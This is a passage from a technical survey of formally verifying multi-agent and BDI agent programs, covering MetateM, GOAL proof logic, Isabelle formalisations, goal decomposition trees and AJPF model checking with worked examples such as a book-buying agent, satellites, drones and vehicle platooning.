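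The theorem needs a more careful test for loops than the one in Fisher's printed algorithm, which checks for an earlier state with the same facts and the same non-empty list of commitments. If the first rover kept detecting both minerals and water, it would explore them in turn forever, and state 3 would be identical to state 1. One reading of the test would reject this run, although the rover never postpones a commitment for long. Fisher later describes the test as a limit on how long a commitment can remain unfulfilled, which avoids the problem.

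Kowalski and Sadri dispute an earlier claim that MetateM's procedure is complete. They argue that it produces only reactive histories, so it misses the history in which the agent goes indoors before the wolf appears. Their argument is consistent with Fisher's theorem, which guarantees only that the procedure will find some model, not that it could find every model. The criticism also depends on how the procedure chooses a state. Fisher's published version allows any state consistent with the constraints, so the agent can go indoors for no reason before the wolf appears. An implementation that treats everything as false unless a rule requires it to be true would miss that history.

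### What the guarantees assume about the environment

MetateM's theorem appears stronger than the one for LPS, because it does not assume that the agent finishes what it starts. But it relies on the agent being able to go back. Consider a robot with these rules:

```
start  ⇒ accept ∨ decline
accept ⇒ ○deliver
true   ⇒ ○¬deliver
```

If the robot first chooses to accept an order, it must both deliver and not deliver at the next moment. This is impossible, so it returns to the first state and declines instead. Backtracking works while the robot is only computing, but not if accepting means sending a message to the customer. Fisher therefore forbids agents in a multi-agent system from backtracking past a message they have broadcast, and suggests that they finish searching before they communicate. The theorem then covers the search but not what happens after the message.

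A set of rules can also have a model and still be impossible to follow in some environments. Suppose a robot must answer a call at the next moment, and must stay silent at the moment after an alarm. It can follow both rules as long as calls and alarms never coincide. If they do coincide, the robot has to violate one of the rules, and backtracking doesn't help because the robot chose neither event. In LPS, this leaves a goal tree that the agent cannot solve, so the soundness theorem doesn't apply. To guarantee that the agent can follow the rules in every environment, one would have to show that it can respond to every possible sequence of external events without knowing the later ones in advance.

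LPS makes two further assumptions about timing. The agent must process every event before the next moment, because it keeps no record from which it could recover a missed event. When it chooses its actions in step 4, it must also know which external events are about to happen. The robot avoided spraying at time 4 because the cycle took account of the colleague at that same moment, but a real robot might already have started spraying.

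Finally, both theorems are about the history that the agent constructs. When an LPS agent acts, it updates its state with the effects the designer specified, even if the extinguisher it used was empty. MetateM goes further, because its agent fulfils a commitment by marking a proposition as true. This is enough if the proposition is a command such as "explore minerals" and the hardware carries it out. In another of Fisher's examples, the agent is committed to ◇paper_completed. Rules can prevent the agent from marking the paper as complete before the text and bibliography are, but the agent can mark those as complete too, so it could fulfil every commitment even if no one had written the paper.

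## Proving agent programs correct by deduction

LPS and MetateM agents run their specification directly. Other agents run a program that only pairs situations with actions, so someone has to prove separately that following it achieves the agent's goals. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* (de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, 2002) introduced the agent language GOAL and a logic for such proofs. Both are based on UNITY, Mani Chandy and Jayadev Misra's language for parallel programs.

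### Beliefs, goals and conditional actions

A GOAL agent's mental state consists of two sets of formulas, a belief base and a goal base. B φ means that the belief base entails φ, and G φ means that φ is in the goal base. The beliefs must be consistent, and the goals must satisfy two conditions:

- No goal is a contradiction or follows from what the agent already believes.
- If a goal entails ψ and the agent does not yet believe ψ, then ψ is a goal too.

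An agent with the goal of buying two books therefore also has the goal of buying each one. The converse does not hold, since an agent can have the goals of being at home and being at the movies without having the goal of being in both places at once. It can hold conflicting goals and achieve them one after the other.

A GOAL program is a set of conditional actions of the form "condition → do(action)", where the condition is about the agent's beliefs and goals. After an action changes the agent's beliefs, the agent drops exactly those goals that it now believes have been achieved. This is the blind commitment that Rao and Georgeff stated as an axiom about an ideal agent. GOAL builds it into how programs run, although the programmer can override it. The action drop(φ) removes every goal that entails φ, and adopt(φ) adds φ as a goal.

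At each step of a run, a scheduler picks one conditional action. If the action is not possible at that moment, nothing changes. The fairness assumption is that the scheduler picks every conditional action infinitely often.

### From single actions to whole runs

Proofs in GOAL's logic start from Hoare triples. The triple {φ} b {ψ} means that if φ holds and the agent attempts b, then ψ holds afterwards. If b is impossible, nothing changes, so ψ must already hold for the triple to be true.

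The designer writes triples that specify how each action changes the agent's beliefs and what it leaves unchanged. The logic supplies the triples for goals. The most important goal triple is {G φ} a {B φ ∨ G φ}, which means that if an agent has goal φ and performs an action that drops no goals, it afterwards either still has the goal or believes it has been achieved.

Three operators extend this to whole runs. As before, W is the weak "until".

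- φ unless ψ means □(φ → φ W ψ): once φ holds, it stays true until ψ comes true, if ψ ever does.
- φ ensures ψ means that φ unless ψ holds, and also □(φ → ◇ψ).
- φ leads to ψ, written φ ↦ ψ, holds if one can get from φ to ψ by chaining "ensures" steps and combining separate cases. It implies □(φ → ◇ψ).

To prove φ ensures ψ, it is enough to show that

1. {φ ∧ ¬ψ} b {φ ∨ ψ} holds for every conditional action b in the program, and
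2. {φ ∧ ¬ψ} b {ψ} holds for at least one of them.

To see why, suppose that φ holds and ψ never comes true. Then φ stays true forever, by the first condition. By fairness, the scheduler eventually picks the action from the second condition, which makes ψ true and contradicts the assumption.

The proof therefore needs only the program text and the designer's triples, without any examination of individual runs. It also rules out the idle robots that satisfied the commitment theorems of Cohen and Levesque and of Rao and Georgeff, because every "ensures" step proved this way requires one of the agent's own actions to bring about the result.

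### The book-buying agent

The example in de Boer and colleagues is an agent that buys two books from an online shop: *The Intentional Stance* by Daniel Dennett (T) and *Intentions, Plans, and Practical Reason* by Michael Bratman (I). Its program has four rules, in which b can be either book:

```
1. B(at home page or cart page), G bought(b)      → go to the shop's main page
2. B(at main page), not B in_cart(b), G bought(b) → search for b
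3. B(at b's page), G bought(b)                    → put b in the cart
4. B in_cart(b), G bought(b)                      → pay
```

The designer specifies the actions as follows:

| Action | What the agent must believe first | What it believes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the main page | nothing in particular | it is at the main page |
| Search for b | it is at the main page | it is at b's page |
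| Put b in the cart | it is at b's page | b is in the cart, and it is at the cart page |
| Pay | it is at the cart page with a book in the cart | it has bought every book in the cart, and it is at the main page |

The agent starts at its user's home page with an empty cart. The proof must show that this state, together with the goal G(bought(T) ∧ bought(I)), leads to B(bought(T) ∧ bought(I)).

The proof relies on two facts that no action can change. One is an invariant: the agent always believes that it cannot be at two pages at once. The other concerns the property

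status(b) = (B in_cart(b) ∧ G bought(b)) ∨ B bought(b)

Once status(b) is true, it stays true, so a book in the cart remains there until the agent has bought it. Checking each action proves this. Paying at the cart page turns the first half of status(b) into the second, and the agent cannot pay anywhere else. The other actions do not change the cart or the purchases, so by the triple for goals the agent keeps its goal of buying b.

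The main proof is a chain of seven "ensures" steps. The agent keeps the goal of buying each book it has not yet bought.

| Step | From | To | Action that achieves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | home page, cart empty | main page, cart empty | go to the main page |
| 2 | main page, cart empty | T's page or I's page | search |
| 3 | T's page, I not in the cart | cart page, T in the cart | put T in the cart |
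| 4 | cart page, T in the cart, I not | main page, status(T), I not in the cart | go to the main page, or pay |
| 5 | main page, status(T), I not in the cart | I's page, status(T) | search for I |
| 6 | I's page, status(T) | cart page, status(T), I in the cart | put I in the cart |
| 7 | cart page, status(T), I in the cart | both books bought | pay |

Steps 3 to 7 cover the case where the agent finds T first. The proof for the case where it finds I first is the same with the two books swapped. Because the proof uses status(T) from step 4 onwards, it covers both an agent that pays for T at once and one that keeps shopping with T in its cart.

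The paper's version of step 4 is false because it does not require the agent to be at the cart page. An agent that already has T in its cart could be at I's page and put I in the cart before returning to the main page.

### A gap in the last step

The paper proves step 1 in some detail and leaves the others to the reader. Step 7 is false for the program as printed. When the agent is on the cart page with both books in the cart, rule 4 lets it pay, but rule 1 also lets it go to the main page because it still has books to buy.

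If the scheduler picks rule 1, the agent is stuck. It cannot search, because rule 2 applies only to books that are not in the cart. It cannot pay either, because it is no longer at the cart page, and no rule takes it back there. Fairness does not exclude this run, because the scheduler keeps picking rule 4 even though paying is never possible again.

Adding the condition "not B in_cart(b)" to rule 1 fixes the program. The agent then leaves the cart page only if it still needs a book that is not in the cart. Steps 1 and 4 still work, and at step 7 the agent can only pay.

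### When the shop's page does not respond

Suppose a search sometimes times out and leaves the agent at the main page. Steps 2 and 5 then fail, because the triple {B(at main page)} search for b {B(at b's page)} is false. The first condition for "ensures" still holds, since the agent stays where it was, but the second fails because no action is certain to bring the agent to a book's page. If the main page does not load, the proof fails at step 1.

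The fairness assumption does not help, because it guarantees only that the agent keeps trying. The proof would also need the assumption that a search repeated often enough eventually succeeds.

GOAL's semantics cannot express an unreliable search. An action's effect is a function of the agent's current beliefs, so the same search from the same beliefs always has the same result. A designer could keep the original triple and have the agent believe that the page has loaded whenever it searches. The repaired program would still satisfy the theorem, which is only about the agent's beliefs, but the agent might believe it had bought two books when its searches had returned only error pages.

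### Machine-checked proofs in Isabelle

Isabelle is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if a small trusted core can check every step. Alexander Birch Jensen used it to formalise GOAL's logic in stages. *Towards Verifying GOAL Agents in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) covers mental states and the rules for reasoning about beliefs and goals. *Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents* (2022) covers the whole framework, including Hoare triples and the temporal operators, in about 2,400 lines. Isabelle checked that the proof rules are sound.

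The formal version also avoids two errors in the original definitions:

- Suppose the book-buying agent believes that it has bought T but not I, and then finds out that its payment for T failed. Buying T should become a goal again, because it follows from the goal of buying both. But in the 2002 definition, ordinary actions only ever remove goals, so this goal would not return. Jensen's version stores the main goals and works out the others from them when needed. Jensen chose this to keep the goal base finite, but it also solves the problem.
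- The 2002 rule that goals persist covers every action except drop(φ) itself, where φ is the goal in question. But drop(bought(T)) also removes the goal of buying both books, because that goal entails bought(T). Jensen's rule excludes all drop actions.

If the designer's triples contradict each other, no agent can satisfy them, and a proof that relies on them is worthless. Jensen therefore also requires a proof that at least one way of updating beliefs satisfies all the triples.

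The example is an agent in a simplified version of Blocks World for Teams, a simulated environment in which agents fetch blocks from rooms. The agent starts in a drop zone, goes to a room, walks up to a block, picks it up, carries it back and puts it down. The proof has five "leads to" steps and, with the agent's specification, takes about 1,100 lines. The agent has only one possible action at a time, so the example does not test the situation that made step 7 of the book-buying proof fail, where two actions are possible. Anyone who tried to prove step 7 in Isabelle would have to supply a triple for rule 1, and would find that the triple is false.

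Isabelle checks the proof about the logical specification, but not whether the specification matches the program. *Towards Verifying a Blocks World for Teams GOAL Agent* (Jensen, 2021) describes how to translate GOAL code into the logic, but the Isabelle work does not include this translation. The framework also handles only a single agent and formulas without variables, and Jensen notes that writing the proofs by hand can be tedious. It is still a practical advance, because work on logics for verifying such agents had remained mostly theoretical, according to *On using Theorem Proving for Cognitive Agent-oriented Programming* (Jensen, Hindriks and Villadsen, 2021).

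Baston's thesis *Agent-Based Logics in Dependent Type Theory* (2025) uses type theory, the basis of several proof assistants, to formalise logics of what groups of agents know and what coalitions can achieve. Its results are about the logics themselves, whereas Jensen's example is a proof about a particular agent.

### Goal decomposition trees

GOAL's proofs require the designer to find the chain of intermediate states. In *Agent Design with Goal Decomposition Trees* (Mermet, Simon and Zanuttini, 2008), the designer writes down this structure when specifying the agent, as a tree of goals with the agent's main goal at the root. Each goal has a satisfaction condition, and the designer either splits the goal into subgoals or assigns it a single action.

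Each action that may fail has a precondition, an effect and a property that holds if the action fails. For example, if a robot at position x tries to move one cell to the right, its new position x′ is x + 1 if the move succeeds and x if something is in the way.

Each of the eight ways to split a goal has its own proof obligation, a statement that the designer must prove. Mermet and colleagues set out the obligations for SeqAnd and Iter in full. The others in this table follow from what the operators do.

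| Operator | What the agent does | What the designer must prove |
|---|---|---|
| SeqAnd | Achieves one subgoal, then the other | Achieving both in this order achieves the goal |
| And | The same, in either order | The same for both orders |
| SeqOr | Tries one subgoal and, if it fails, the other | Achieving the first achieves the goal, and so does achieving the second after the first has failed |
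| Or | The same, starting with either | The same for both orders |
| SyncSeqAnd, SyncSeqOr | As SeqAnd and SeqOr, but keeps other agents from changing chosen variables between the subgoals | As for SeqAnd and SeqOr, but the proof can also use what the agent knew about those variables after the first subgoal |
| Case | Picks a subgoal whose condition holds | Some condition always holds, and each subgoal achieves the goal when its condition holds |
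| Iter | Repeats one subgoal until it has achieved the goal | Some quantity decreases with every repetition, and the goal holds when it reaches its minimum |

For a single action, the designer must prove that its precondition holds whenever the agent reaches it, and that its effect satisfies the goal. Each proof involves only one goal and its immediate subgoals, so the designer can change one part of the tree without redoing every proof. The method also generates an automaton that executes the tree.

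As an example, suppose a robot at (x, y) must reach a fixed cell (x_t, y_t) on a grid. The designer splits this goal with Iter, and the repeated subgoal is to get closer: d′ < d, where d is the distance to the target. This subgoal is split with Case into a horizontal move of one cell, if x ≠ x_t, and a vertical move of one cell, if y ≠ y_t. For the decreasing quantity, the designer chooses v = |x − x_t| + |y − y_t|. Iter then requires proofs that

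- if v′ = 0, the robot is at the target, and
- if the robot has got closer and v′ ≠ 0, then v′ < v.

The first is true. The second depends on how the designer defines d. It follows immediately if d is the same sum as v, but it is false if d is the straight-line distance. For example, with the target at (0, 0), moving from (5, 0) to (3, 3) reduces the straight-line distance from 5 to about 4.2 but increases v from 5 to 6.

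The robot would never make this jump, because it moves one cell at a time towards the target. But the obligation for Iter uses only the condition "get closer", not the actions below it in the tree. This makes it possible to check each part of the tree separately, though it also means the designer has to strengthen the condition, for example by defining d as the sum.

The quantity must also decrease when the subgoal fails. Suppose the book-buying agent repeats its search until the page loads, and a failed search changes nothing. Then no quantity decreases and the designer cannot prove the obligation, which is the correct result because the page may never load. With SeqOr, the agent could instead search once and order by phone if the search fails. The designer can prove that this works if the phone order is certain to succeed.

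Unlike GOAL, the method allows the environment to change between any two of the agent's actions. In another example, an agent must locate a second agent and then go to it. The second agent may move after being located, so the obligation for SeqAnd keeps only what the first step established about the first agent's own variables, such as its estimate of the second agent's position. The designer can prove that the first agent reaches the estimated position, but not that it meets the second agent.

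### Plans that the agent revises

In both GOAL and goal decomposition trees, the program stays the same while the agent runs. But agents written in 3APL, an earlier language from Hindriks and colleagues, can rewrite their own plans. A 3APL rule allows an agent to replace one plan with another if the agent believes a given condition.

Rules that let an agent replace its plans make proofs harder. Dynamic logic, a standard logic for programs, uses formulas of the form [π]φ, which means that φ holds whenever plan π finishes. Normally one can analyse a plan part by part, because [π₁; π₂]φ is equivalent to [π₁][π₂]φ. But suppose the delivery robot has a rule that replaces "drive; release" with "go back" if it believes that the door is locked. Neither "drive" nor "release" alone matches the rule. By analysing the two steps separately, one can therefore prove that the parcel is delivered, even though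 a robot with the whole plan may turn back.

van Riemsdijk (2006), in *Cognitive Agent Programming*, developed a dynamic logic for such plans, with an axiom system that is sound and complete for plans with a limit on the number of revisions. The thesis also shows how to derive results about plans without this limit, and identifies a restricted form of revision rule for which one can again analyse plans part by part.

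Alechina, Dastani and colleagues, in *Using Theorem Proving to Verify Properties of Agent Programs* (2010), use a related logic for SimpleAPL, a fragment of 3APL and similar languages. They translate an agent program into a formula of the logic so that a theorem prover can check safety and liveness properties automatically. They show that the logic matches how programs run under two example execution strategies, which are rules for ordering the agent's steps. A proof in GOAL's logic, by contrast, covers every fair order.

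## Model checking agent programs

A model checker would have found the gap in step 7 of the book-buying proof automatically. It starts the agent at the home page, tries every action the program allows, and does the same from each new state. The agent can be on any of five pages, and each of the two books is outside the cart, in the cart or bought, so there are at most 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 states. In one run, the agent puts both books in the cart and then returns to the main page, where it can do nothing more. The model checker prints this run as a counterexample.

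### Searching for a run that breaks the property

To check a property, the tool looks for a run that violates it. A violation of □p is a finite path to a state where p is false. A violation of ◇p is a path that enters a loop and has p false in every state, and an agent stuck in one state counts as looping. For longer formulas, the tool turns the negated formula into an automaton and searches through pairs of a program state and an automaton state. If it explores every pair without finding a violation, the property holds in every run of the model.

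The search ends only if the agent keeps returning to earlier states. A KGP agent never returns to an earlier state, because KB₀ keeps a dated record of everything that happens. To model check a KGP agent, we would have to limit the length of its runs or let it delete old records.

### From AgentSpeak to AJPF

Rafael Bordini, Michael Fisher, Willem Visser and Michael Wooldridge did the first major work on model checking belief-desire-intention programs. They defined AgentSpeak(F), a finite-state version of AgentSpeak, and translated its programs into the input language of SPIN, an established model checker. In *Model Checking of vGOAL*, Yang and Holvoet (2024) object that this approach verifies an abstract version of the system instead of its implementation, and that the translation is hard to understand.

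Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), by Dennis, Fisher and others, checks agent programs without translating them. The agent program runs in an interpreter written in Java, and the interpreter runs on Java PathFinder, a virtual machine that can save a state, follow one option to its end, and return to try another. With several agents, a scheduler selects which one runs next, and AJPF tries each choice. AJPF also detects states it has already explored. *Model Checking AORTA* (2015) describes how it builds pairs of program and automaton states only when they are needed.

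AJPF therefore checks the code that will control the robot, which matters for certification. But each agent step takes many Java steps, so the search is slow. Yang and Holvoet cite a property that took 65 seconds to check in SPIN and 9 hours in AJPF, about 500 times as long.

### Writing properties about beliefs, goals and actions

Dennis and colleagues define AJPF's property language. Besides the temporal operators, it has five operators that look up something in the running program:

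- B_a f: f follows from agent a's beliefs, as the interpreter works them out.
- G_a f: f is one of a's goals.
- I_a f: f is one of a's goals, and a has selected a plan for it.
- A_a f: the last action to change the environment was f, and a performed it.
- P(f): f is a percept that holds in the environment in which the program runs, such as a simulation.

Unlike in Cohen and Levesque's logic, the agent need not believe every consequence of its beliefs, because the tool only queries a database.

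For the delivery robot r, we can write an achievement property and a response property:

- ◇ B_r delivered
- □(B_r call(c) → ◇ A_r answer(c)), for each call c on a fixed list

The achievement property means that in every run, "delivered" follows from the robot's beliefs at some point, regardless of where the parcel is. The response property means that whenever the robot believes call c has come in, its command to answer c is, then or later, the last action to have changed the environment. The robot could satisfy this property while answering a call that nobody made or failing to answer a real call that its microphone missed.

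The identifier c is necessary. Without it, the property would be □(B_r call → ◇ A_r answer). If the robot had answered one call and done nothing since, its last action would still be an answer when the next call came in, so the formula would be true even if the robot ignored the new call.

The f in these operators must be a single fact without variables. One can therefore write □¬B_r bad, but not the stronger □B_r¬bad or that the robot believes it will eventually deliver. *A Complete Mental Temporal Logic for Intelligent Agents* (Cao, 2025) gives a model checking algorithm for a richer logic, which adds modal operators for belief, preference and intention to branching-time logic.

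The intention operator is useful when success depends on events outside the agent's control. In one example from Dennis and colleagues, a robot lifts rubble off a trapped person until its sensors report that the area is clear. They could not prove that the robot eventually believes the person is free, because the sensors may never report this. They did prove that once the robot believes it knows where the person is, it eventually either believes the person is free or intends to free them.

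### Satellites that fly in formation

Dennis and colleagues' most detailed case is a group of satellites in low Earth orbit. Each satellite is in view of a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass, so it has to handle many problems by itself. It has thrusters on three axes, each with two fuel lines. Its agent must move it into position in a formation and, if a fuel line breaks, switch to the other one.

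The agent is written in Gwendolen, a language designed for verification. It queries a separate program for a plan to reach its position, executes the plan, and then holds the position. Other software turns sensor readings such as "fuel pressure is 65.3" into facts such as "thruster x is broken".

For the check, Dennis and colleagues removed everything except the agent. They used the surrounding software's code to list the facts it could pass to the agent: that the satellite is close to a position, that a thruster is broken, which fuel line a thruster is using, and that a plan is available. Each time the agent acts, the test environment randomly selects from these facts. AJPF branches at every random choice, so it covers every possible selection.

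In simplified notation, these are two assumptions and the property that relies on them:

```
Planning succeeds:   □(A ask_for_plan → ◇ B have_plan)
Execution succeeds:  □(A execute_plan → ◇ B in_position)

Planning succeeds ∧ Execution succeeds  →  ◇ B holding_position
```

An agent that never asked for a plan would satisfy both assumptions and fail the property, so the check excludes idle agents.

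The formula has to apply to one run at a time. The semantics printed in the paper includes "in all runs" in the definition of "until", so "Planning succeeds", read literally, would be a claim about all runs together. That claim would be false, since the random environment sometimes provides no plan, and the whole formula would then be trivially true. AJPF avoids this because its automata check each run separately.

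These are some of the results, on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The states are pairs of program and automaton states.

| Agent | Property | What can go wrong | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | If planning and execution succeed, it eventually believes it is holding its position | No thruster breaks | 33 | 10 s |
| Follower | If planning succeeds, it eventually believes it is holding its position, or it believes a thruster is broken | x, y and z can break | 16,609 | 1 h 19 min |
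| Follower | If planning, execution and repairs succeed, it eventually believes it is holding its position | Only x can break | 2,890 | 7 min |
| Leader | If all four followers report back, it eventually believes they are in a line | No failures | 1,381 | 18 min |
| Leader | If all four report back, it eventually believes they are in a line whenever it has believed they are in a square | No failures | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min |

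The agents had already been tested in simulation, where a "gremlin" program inserted faults, and on physical models in a laboratory. The analysis still found situations they could not handle. An agent could receive news of a broken thruster after aborting its manoeuvre, or a thruster it had repaired could break again. The programmers added plans for these cases.

Two of the formulas are weaker than their descriptions. One, the property about repairs, assumes that a broken thruster never leads the agent to abort. Dennis and colleagues treat this as an assumption about the environment, but aborting is something the agent does. An agent that aborted whenever thruster x broke would violate the assumption in exactly those runs, so it would still satisfy the property.

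Another formula is meant to express that the leader never assigns one satellite to two positions. As printed, it only prevents a satellite assigned to the left from being assigned to both the middle and the right, so a satellite could be assigned to the left and the middle without violating it. Someone still has to compare the formula with the requirement, because model checking only determines whether the formula holds.

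### Why perceptions are arbitrary

The random environment replaces a model of space, fuel and sensors. Every real sequence of perceptions should be among the random ones, so a property that holds for all the random sequences also holds in orbit. This argument works only if the list of facts the agent can perceive is complete and the timing is realistic. In the satellite checks, perceptions change only when the agent acts, because Dennis and colleagues treat reasoning as instantaneous. The checks therefore do not cover a thruster breaking while the agent is deciding what to do.

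Arbitrary perceptions suit safety properties better than achievement. An environment that may report anything may also never report success, so most achievement properties fail unless one adds assumptions. For example, Dennis and colleagues checked a robot that searches a 3 × 3 grid for a trapped person. AJPF showed that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it eventually believes it has been at each of the nine squares. To conclude that it finds the person, they added three premises:

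- the robot believes it sees a human exactly when it is in the same square as the person;
- it believes it is at a square exactly when it is there;
- the person does not move.

An automatic prover then derived that the robot finds the person. Without the last premise, the conclusion does not follow, because the person could always move to a square that the robot has just left.

In another case, a separate proof supplies the missing premise. Sarah Loos and colleagues had proved that cars do not collide if they accelerate only at a safe distance from the car in front. Dennis and colleagues checked that their cruise control agent follows this rule:

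□(A accelerate → B safe)

The agent receives "safe" as a perception. If the formula that calculates this value left out the distance a car covers before it reacts, the check would still succeed, but the cars could collide.

Model checking can also produce a counterexample that could never happen. For example, the cruise control check includes runs in which the driver brakes and accelerates at the same moment. A programmer can exclude these runs, but a faulty sensor might report both at once.

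### A drone in changing weather

Designers can specify how the environment may change instead of allowing arbitrary perceptions. Archibald, Calder and colleagues do this for agents written in the language CAN in *Verifying BDI Agents in Dynamic Environments*. They represent the agent and its environment as bigraphs, which are graphs that show where things are and how they are connected. Rules that rewrite the graphs generate all possible runs. Their earlier paper, *Modelling and verifying BDI agents with bigraphs* (2022), shows how to represent CAN itself, including its recovery from failed plans.

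An action in this model changes the environment, and the agent learns of the effect only when it next perceives. If someone undoes the effect before then, the agent never believes it occurred. A KGP agent, by contrast, derives the effect as soon as it records the action.

The example is a drone that patrols until it detects an object and then returns to base. In harsh weather it should park and wait. Archibald and colleagues checked that it never returns in harsh weather, and found two ways in which it could:

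- While the drone is parking, an object comes into view. This achieves the goal of detecting something, so the drone moves on to the next step of its plan and flies home.
- The weather turns harsh just after the drone has detected an object, and nothing in the plan makes it check the weather before it returns.

They fixed the first flaw by adding good weather to the success condition of the patrol goal. To fix the second, they made the return a goal too, with a plan that pauses in harsh weather.

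| | Original design | Corrected design |
|---|---|---|
| Never returns in harsh weather | false | true |
| Always finishes its mission | false | false |
| Takes up every new task | true | true |
| States | 167 | 282 |
| Time to build the model | 54 s | 129 s |

The corrected drone can still fail to finish, because there may be no object to detect or the weather may turn harsh every time it is about to fly. No change to the program could prevent the object from being absent.

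Archibald and colleagues' method covers only the environments that the designer's rules allow, although they describe it as covering all possible environments. In this example, harsh weather improves only after the drone has waited, and an object never disappears once it is there to detect. Returning is also a single action, so the safety property does not cover a storm that begins during the flight.

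### From possible failure to probable success

Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm calculate how likely an agent is to succeed, whereas ordinary model checkers report a property as false whether it fails in one run out of a million or in every run. In *Quantitative Verification and Strategy Synthesis for BDI Agents*, Archibald, Calder and colleagues translate CAN programs into Markov decision processes, models in which the agent makes some of the choices and chance decides the outcome of actions. The checker then finds the highest and lowest probability of success over all the ways the agent could choose.

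In the first example, a robot must wrap two products and move them to storage before they decay. Wrapping and moving each fail 30% of the time with a cheap bag and 10% of the time with an expensive one. The robot can choose the cheap bag only while enough time remains.

| Outcome | Highest probability |
|---|---|
| Both products stored | 0.6561 |
| Both stored, at least one in a cheap bag | 0.3969 |
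| Both stored, both in cheap bags | 0 |

With expensive bags, four actions must succeed, so the probability of storing both products is 0.9⁴ = 0.6561. With one cheap bag, it is 0.7² × 0.9² = 0.3969. Finding out which choices the deadlines allow is harder. The checker returns the best schedule, which is to wrap the more urgent product, wrap the other one, and only then move both. The lowest probability of storing both is 0, because a poor schedule can miss the deadlines.

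In the second example, a rover must visit two sites, do an experiment at each, and return to base. Its movements never fail. The highest probability of success is 1, but the lowest is again 0, because the rover can drive to site 1, switch to its other task before doing the experiment, drive to site 2, and switch back. CAN discards plans that have failed, so the rover eventually has no plan left. Requiring the agent not to neglect either task would not prevent this, because both tasks keep getting turns. Storm can calculate the schedule that completes both experiments with the least travel, and a designer can build this schedule into the agent.

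The same researchers had to write such schedules by hand in their earlier paper, *Probabilistic BDI Agents*. An agent can also use a model checker while it runs. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) proposes that an agent query a PRISM model of itself to compare the consequences of its options before it chooses.

### State explosion

All these examples are small because the number of states grows quickly. Ten facts that can each be true or false give 1,024 possible inputs after every action, and twenty give more than a million. Two agents with 1,000 states each can have a million joint states. Longer formulas also make the automaton larger. Dennis and colleagues could not check the property about repairs with all three thrusters at risk, because the extra assumptions made the automaton too large to build in a reasonable time.

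One remedy is to leave out some inputs and publish a list of the rest, as Dennis and colleagues did for each satellite property. Readers can then see that a result does not cover, for instance, a break in thruster y.

Another approach is to check agents one at a time and combine the results by deduction. Suppose one robot searches for a trapped person and another lifts the rubble. AJPF can show separately that the searcher sends a message when it believes it has found someone, and that the lifter comes to believe the person is free once it receives such a message. If messages always arrive, it follows that whenever the searcher believes it has found someone, the lifter eventually believes the person is free. AJPF does not have to explore the joint states of the two robots.

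### A vehicle that joins a platoon

Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, also had to deal with time, which AJPF does not model. A platoon is a line of vehicles that automatically follow a human driver in front. To join one, the vehicle's Gwendolen agent goes through these steps:

1. It asks the leader for permission and waits for an agreement.
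2. It starts the lane change, which a human driver carries out.
3. In the right lane, it switches on automatic speed control and approaches the vehicle ahead.
4. When it is close enough, it switches on automatic steering.
5. It reports to the leader and waits for confirmation.

The agent must not start the lane change before it has the agreement. Kamali and colleagues state this requirement with the weak "until" and then give a simpler instance:

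```
Requirement:  □(G join → (¬A change_lane W B agreement))
Instance:     □(G join ∧ ¬B agreement) → □¬A change_lane
```

The instance applies only to runs in which no agreement ever comes. If a vehicle changes lane at time 5 and receives the agreement at time 10, the run violates the requirement but not the instance. Checking the instance still detects this error because perceptions are arbitrary. If the vehicle can change lane too early, there is another run that begins in the same way but in which the leader never sends anything. In that run, the vehicle keeps its goal of joining and changes lane without ever getting an agreement, which violates the instance. In a test environment where the leader always agreed, the instance would be trivially true even if the vehicle changed lane too early.

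AJPF took about 12 hours to check the agent. To check timing, Kamali and colleagues modelled a leader and three vehicles as timed automata (automata with clocks) and reduced each agent to its inputs and outputs. The model checker Uppaal took less than 3 seconds to verify properties of this model, for example that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds.

The belief and timing results can provably be combined. If each agent satisfies its belief properties in an untimed environment that allows everything the real one could do, and the timed model satisfies the timing properties, then the whole system satisfies both. No property may mix belief and time, so the method can't verify a property such as "the vehicle believes within 60 seconds that it has joined", although KGP agents have just this kind of goal with a deadline.

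The theorem also requires the timed automata to match the agent code. Kamali and colleagues built the automata by hand, then extracted temporal formulas from them and checked those formulas on the code. These checks are evidence of a match, but the formulas might not cover every difference.

Even with this division of work, the agent was close to the limit of what AJPF could handle. Kamali and colleagues left out the procedures for coping with communication delays and for dissolving the platoon, because AJPF could not verify any property when they were included. A later paper by Kamali, Linker and Fisher (2018), *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time*, adds a separate model of the road space that each vehicle needs.

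### Faster tools and smaller agents

One way to speed up the search is to use AJPF only to generate a model and then check it with a faster tool such as SPIN or PRISM. The largest case in the comparison that Yang and Holvoet cite had only 408 states.

Yang and Holvoet's language, vGOAL, extends GOAL. Their translator turns a program into a model for NuSMV, another established model checker, or for Storm, and they prove that the model is equivalent to the program. To reduce computation, each agent pursues one goal at a time. Its possible actions then depend only on its beliefs and current goal, so the translator can reuse steps it has already calculated when other goals are waiting. They tested the method on a logistics system with three mobile robots. However, the model's accuracy depends on the translation, whereas AJPF runs the agent's own code.

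One can also keep the verified agent small. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) let unverified software navigate an inspection robot through a nuclear waste store. A separate Gwendolen agent watches for obstacles and has one requirement, which is that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. They verified this agent with AJPF and its connection to the robot with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They then tested the system in simulation and in a laboratory.

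A Java program reads the laser scanner and passes the fact "too close" to the agent. Benjumea and colleagues do not verify low-level sensor processing or the middleware that carries messages between the robot's components. The requirement also leaves out the robot's speed and brakes, which affect whether it can stop within 5 cm. The agent plays no part in carrying out the inspection, so the proof cannot show that the robot ever finishes one.

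AJPF is still used for achievement properties too. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends it for Gwendolen agents and gives the example property that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location. The check runs before the robot is deployed, so a slow search does not slow the robot down.

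## How hard it is to decide whether an agent achieves its goals

Kamali and colleagues had to leave parts of their platooning agent out of the check because AJPF could not handle them. A faster tool might have handled them, but some limits apply to every tool. Complexity theory describes these limits by how the time or memory a problem needs in the worst case grows with the size of its input. The problem here is to decide whether every run of a given agent in a given environment reaches a given goal.

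### Checking an agent and designing one

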